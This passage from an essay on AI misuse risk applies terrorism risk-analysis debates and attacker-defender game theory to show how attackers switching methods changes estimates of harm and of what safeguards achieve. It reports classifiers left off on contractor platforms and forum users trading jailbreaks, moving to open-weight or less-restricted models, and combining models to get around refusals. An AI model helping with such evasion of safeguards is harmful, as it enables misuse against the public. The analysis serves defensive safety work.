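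Attackers may also take a path that nobody planned for. In February, Anthropic thought the most likely threat was someone using a publicly known jailbreak to get past its classifiers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that between May 2025 and April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. A model that Anthropic later used to search the transcripts for harmful biological content flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of them from the company's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. Getting hired might have been easier for someone without the skill to defeat the classifiers.

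## How risk estimates change when attackers can switch

The US Department of Homeland Security estimated risk by treating the attacker's behavior as fixed before AI developers did. In 2006 it completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of a terrorist attack with each. The model represented an attack as an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step according to what could happen next. Experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' decisions.

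In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a harsh review. The council accepted that analysts can treat natural disasters as random events, but considered it a fundamental mistake to treat terrorist attacks the same way, because terrorists observe defences and look for weaknesses. It said the probability that terrorists choose a particular attack should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would start from the terrorists' aims, resources and options, and work out which attack the terrorists would prefer given the defences they can see.

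The council also rejected the model's attempt to predict a series of attacks, because the first attack would change all the assumptions behind the estimate. It advised the Department of Homeland Security not to base decisions on the model until the department had corrected these faults and others, including mathematical errors. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, the department promised to use the council's input where it was credible and substantiated.

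### The argument over fixed probabilities

Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended the use of expert probabilities for terrorism. They argued that every probability depends on what the estimator knows, whether the event is a terrorist attack, a flood or a machine failure. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that terrorism is very different, because terrorists may learn what the defender thinks and act on it.

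Experts might rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. Terrorists who see the ranking avoid the top two, which they expect to be well defended, and the bottom two, which look too likely to fail, so they choose the third. The attacks the experts call most likely will then not happen, whatever order the experts put them in. Terrorists who distrust their own judgement might instead attempt whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed. The experts would then be right, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

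Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one of them, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker can make only one attempt and wants only to succeed. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so the defender might put all the protection there.

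But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the attacker would try A, which nobody is defending against. The expected deaths follow from Brown and Cox's figures. In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both attacks would work.

| What the attacker can find out | Expected deaths with heavy protection against B | Expected deaths with light protection against both |
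|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's experts could estimate both chances of success perfectly and still recommend the wrong defence, because the attacker's choice depends on what the attacker knows. Brown and Cox advise choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here that means light protection against both, which results in 60,000 extra expected deaths if the attacker knows nothing.

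Records of past attacks can mislead too. Brown and Cox give a hypothetical history in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks did, so type A looks like the greater danger. But skilled attackers succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B attacks, while unskilled attackers succeeded in 5% and 10%. Type B was easier for both groups and looked harder only because nearly all the skilled attackers had chosen type A. If stronger protection against type A drives all attackers to type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

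The record of AI misuse could be misleading in the same way. If mostly novices have tried a method, its low success rate is poor evidence of what experts could do with it.

Ezell and Collins replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the proposed methods would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) responded that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

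They are right about the general claim. But a counterexample shows only that a formula can mislead, not how often it does or whether another method would do better. Anyone who models an intelligent attacker has to specify what the attacker wants and knows, which for a secretive group is another expert guess. So Ezell's complaint about toy examples still partly applies to the alternatives.

### Letting the attacker move second

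Many of the alternatives are attacker-defender models, which come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do. The defender moves first by distributing guards or money. The attacker sees the result and takes the best remaining option. An analyst works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and picks the defence that leads to the least harm.

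Suppose an attacker values a successful attack on a stadium at 90 and one on a railway station at 60. Each guard at a site lowers the value of attacking it by 1, and the defender has 60 guards. If all past attacks were on stadiums, an analyst who expected the pattern to continue would send every guard to the stadium. Attacking it would then be worth only 30, so the attacker would go to the station, which would still be worth 60. The defender does best by sending 45 guards to the stadium and 15 to the station, which makes attacking either worth 45. Moving a guard from one site to the other would make the site the guard left more attractive.

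*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses how a defender should divide its resources in four settings. In the simplest, protecting one site has no effect on any other, as with the stadium and the station. In the second, the defender can also spend money on border security, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. If the money for the 60 guards instead paid for intelligence work that made every attack worth 50 less to the attacker, the attacker's best option would be worth 40, and changing targets would not help.

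Powell's third setting includes dangers that don't depend on an attacker's choices. New diseases break out naturally, for instance, so preparing hospitals for an epidemic can save lives even if terrorists never use a biological weapon. In the fourth setting, the defender is unsure which targets the terrorists prefer.

AI developers face similar choices. A filter that blocks questions about one kind of weapon is like posting guards at one site. Finding and banning people who are planning violence of any kind is more like intelligence work, because it still helps even if they switch weapons.

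In a simple attacker-defender model, the attacker always notices the best remaining option and takes it, but many ordinary offenders give up when something blocks them. Such models fit a patient, well-informed group better than a teenager using a chatbot. They would overestimate how often attackers switch if they were applied to everyone.

### A worked estimate

A realistic estimate has to assume something between no switching and complete switching, and that assumption can matter more than everything else in the calculation. Imagine 1,000 attackers, one of whom tries a method with a 1% chance of causing 10,000 units of harm. The other 999 commit ordinary attacks that cause 5 units each. The expected harm from the dangerous method is

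1 × 1% × 10,000 = 100

A new AI model then doubles the chance of success to 2%. If nobody changes plans, the expected harm rises to 200. But if the better odds attract nine of the other attackers, ten people now try the method, and the expected harm is

10 × 2% × 10,000 = 2,000

The nine who switched no longer commit their ordinary attacks, which would have caused 9 × 5 = 45 units of harm. Subtracting these leaves 1,955. The method already caused 100 units of expected harm before the new model appeared, so the model has added 1,855. An analyst who assumed that attackers would not switch would have put the increase at 100.

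| People who try the method | Expected harm from it | Ordinary harm avoided | Harm added by the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 5 | 295 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 20 | 880 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 45 | 1,855 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 245 | 9,655 |

The number of attackers who switch is also the least known quantity in the calculation. If uplift trials narrowed the chance of success to between 1.5% and 3%, and only one person tried the method, the added harm would be between 50 and 200 units. If it were instead unclear whether one person or fifty would try it, the added harm could range from 100 to 9,655 units.

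Switching can also reduce harm, as when a group abandons a planned shooting to attempt a biological attack that will almost certainly fail. Here, switching would reduce harm if the dangerous method had less than a 0.05% chance of success.

Subtracting the harm of the attacks that were given up makes little difference here because ordinary attacks do so little harm by comparison. It matters far more when the old and new victims lose similar amounts. If a ransomware gang gives up a victim who would have lost 190 units and attacks one who loses 200, total harm rises by only 10 units. Newcomers give up no earlier attacks, so all the harm they do is added to the total.

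Analysts who study mass-casualty weapons therefore most need to know how many people would try to use them. Those who study extortion also need to know what the criminals would have done otherwise.

### When a safeguard blocks one model

To estimate a safeguard's benefit, analysts similarly have to subtract the harm that blocked users go on to do. After an AI model refuses to help, a user might turn to another company's model, download an open-weight model, commit a different crime or do nothing. The invented figures below show what might happen after a company blocks 100 people who each did 10 units of harm with its model.

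| What they do next | People | Harm each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use another company's model | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Use an open-weight model | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Commit a different crime | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | | 590 |

The benefit of one company's safeguard depends heavily on what everyone else offers. Harm from the company's own service falls by 1,000 units, but total harm falls by only 410. If all the other companies added the same safeguard and the 40 people who had gone to them used open-weight models instead, the remaining harm would fall to 390. If open-weight models then became as useful to criminals as the blocked ones, it would rise to 740.

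Real figures are scarce, but Hughes and colleagues saw signs of some of these shifts on underground forums. Forum members had some early success with jailbreaking the leading chatbots. After late 2024, they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted between a few days and a week. They turned to sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models, which keep working because a downloaded model never changes. But these models were slower, needed a lot of computing power and were generally far less useful than the leading chatbots.

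Evidence that attackers switch to another company's model is weaker. Many forum members reported that DeepSeek had looser restrictions than the American models, which would make it an obvious alternative. The person who attacked the European telecom company used a DeepSeek model, but may never have tried another. The clearest case is the attacker in Talos's logs who switched to an uncensored model after a refusal.

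Some people try to keep using the model that blocked them. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in accounts for the main chatbots and requests for help evading bans. By 2026 the jailbreaks had become more elaborate, and one forum member described combining two companies' models to get around refusals. A company that counts each ban as a success may therefore be counting the same person several times.

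If every chatbot refused to help, many low-skilled attackers might lose little, because they could still use the ready-made attack scripts they already preferred.

The forum study gives no example of a safeguard pushing someone into a different crime, but forum members change their line of work when the market changes. The growth of OnlyFans, a site where people sell sexual content, left some romance fraudsters with fewer victims, so some of them began selling automation services to the legitimate agencies that manage the site's performers. It is unclear whether a chatbot's refusal would also lead people to switch.

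People who give up are the hardest to count because they have no reason to post about it. The frustration on the forums suggests that some people did give up, but the complaints can't show how many of those who complained later committed the same crime another way.

Image generators show what can happen when a safeguard is missing. In 2023 a forum member was selling nonconsensual AI-made nude images of women for $1 each or $75 for 90. In early 2026 the image generator in Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, let ordinary users make sexualised images of real people themselves, which led to calls to ban the platform. The earlier sellers had customers partly because most people couldn't easily make such images. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of these services as a rough measure of how well some safeguards work. A price near zero would suggest that the safeguards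 are weak, although competition among sellers could also push prices down.

### What analysts could do differently

Analysts could give several estimates instead of one, assuming for example that one, ten or fifty people try the dangerous method. But officials would then receive a very wide range, and may ignore it or pick the end they like. Brown and Cox's rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case avoids this, but following it can mean spending a lot of money to prepare for switching that never happens. More research on switching is worth paying for only if its results could change the decision.

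The estimates should also stay simple. The National Research Council found that the department's disease simulations needed data that did not exist. The council wanted a model that officials could rerun quickly whenever someone questioned an assumption.

Analysts could also keep a list of attacks that are feasible but do not yet pay, along with the cost at which each would become profitable. The list would include blackmailing ordinary people with their own files and attacking little-used software. As costs approached that level, analysts could warn the likely victims, and AI companies could give those victims' defenders early access to new models. But most of these attacks would probably never happen, so preparing for them could waste effort better spent on known threats. The list would also give attackers ideas if it leaked.

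A third change would be to track what kinds of misuse occur as well as how much. Developers and police could record who the victims were, what the attacker wanted and whether the attacker had offended before. Without these records, a forecast can get the total amount of misuse right and still miss important changes in who attacks, whom they target and why.

Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of an American military project for predicting political crises. The project's researchers found that they could come close to their targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision with simple models that relied largely on what had happened in the previous period. Such models will fail to predict the start or end of any conflict. A forecast that criminals will do next year what they did this year could score just as well, but it would fail in any year they changed what they did.

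Recording the mix of attacks takes staff time and requires personal information about victims and suspects. Companies would also have to share some of that information to follow users who change services. Even then, a few unusual cases could be due to chance.

A company that announces which dangerous task its model does best could attract people to that task, much as Zawahiri became interested in biological weapons because his enemies warned about them. But secrecy leaves potential victims unprepared and makes a risk estimate hard to check. The National Research Council wanted risk models documented well enough for scientific peer review. A company could publish its methods, its defences and the overall size of the risk, and share its ranking of the most promising attacks only with reviewers and the people who have to stop those attacks.

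Some publicity may reduce the danger. Brown and Cox point out that attackers may give up on an attack if the defender can credibly show it has already found and closed the opening. They also say the defender in their example is safest when the attacker can learn whether each of the two attacks would work, because there is then a 28% chance that neither would and no attack takes place.

Information about defences can reduce the number of attacks while increasing the number that succeed. Before any extra protection, an attacker who knows nothing chooses B and succeeds 60% of the time. One who can investigate both plans succeeds 72% of the time, because they never waste their one attempt on a plan that would fail. Information deters attackers if it convinces them that no plan would work, but it helps them if it reveals one that would.

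### Can such estimates support any conclusion?

If nobody knows how many attackers would switch, an analyst can get almost any risk estimate by choosing that number. A company could assume that nobody switches and call its model safe, while a campaigner could assume that fifty do and demand a ban. This is a fair objection to any single figure, including an estimate that treats attackers as fixed. Such an estimate assumes that nobody switches, which is easier to overlook because the assumption doesn't have to be written down.

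One way to limit the analyst's freedom is to ask how many people would have to switch before the decision changed. In the example with 1,000 attackers, suppose a safeguard would bring the chance of success back down to 1% and lead everyone to return to their original plans. Its expense and inconvenience are equivalent to 500 units of harm. If three people would otherwise try the dangerous method, the safeguard prevents 490 units and isn't quite worth having. If four would, it prevents 685 and is worth having. The company and the campaigner therefore only have to agree on whether more than three people would try the method.

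Evidence can sometimes settle that narrower question. Records of past plots give some idea of how many groups have sought a particular weapon, and how many gave up or turned to something else. For profitable crimes, the costs and likely takings show whether switching would make sense. If the evidence is consistent with either three people or thirty, the analyst can still say which decision would be the worse mistake.

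Analysts can also commit in advance to what evidence would change their estimates. Someone who predicts that a new model will attract ten attackers to a method within a year should lower the estimate if thorough monitoring finds only one. This works best for models that a company runs itself. With open-weight models, monitoring may find only one attacker because the others can't be observed.
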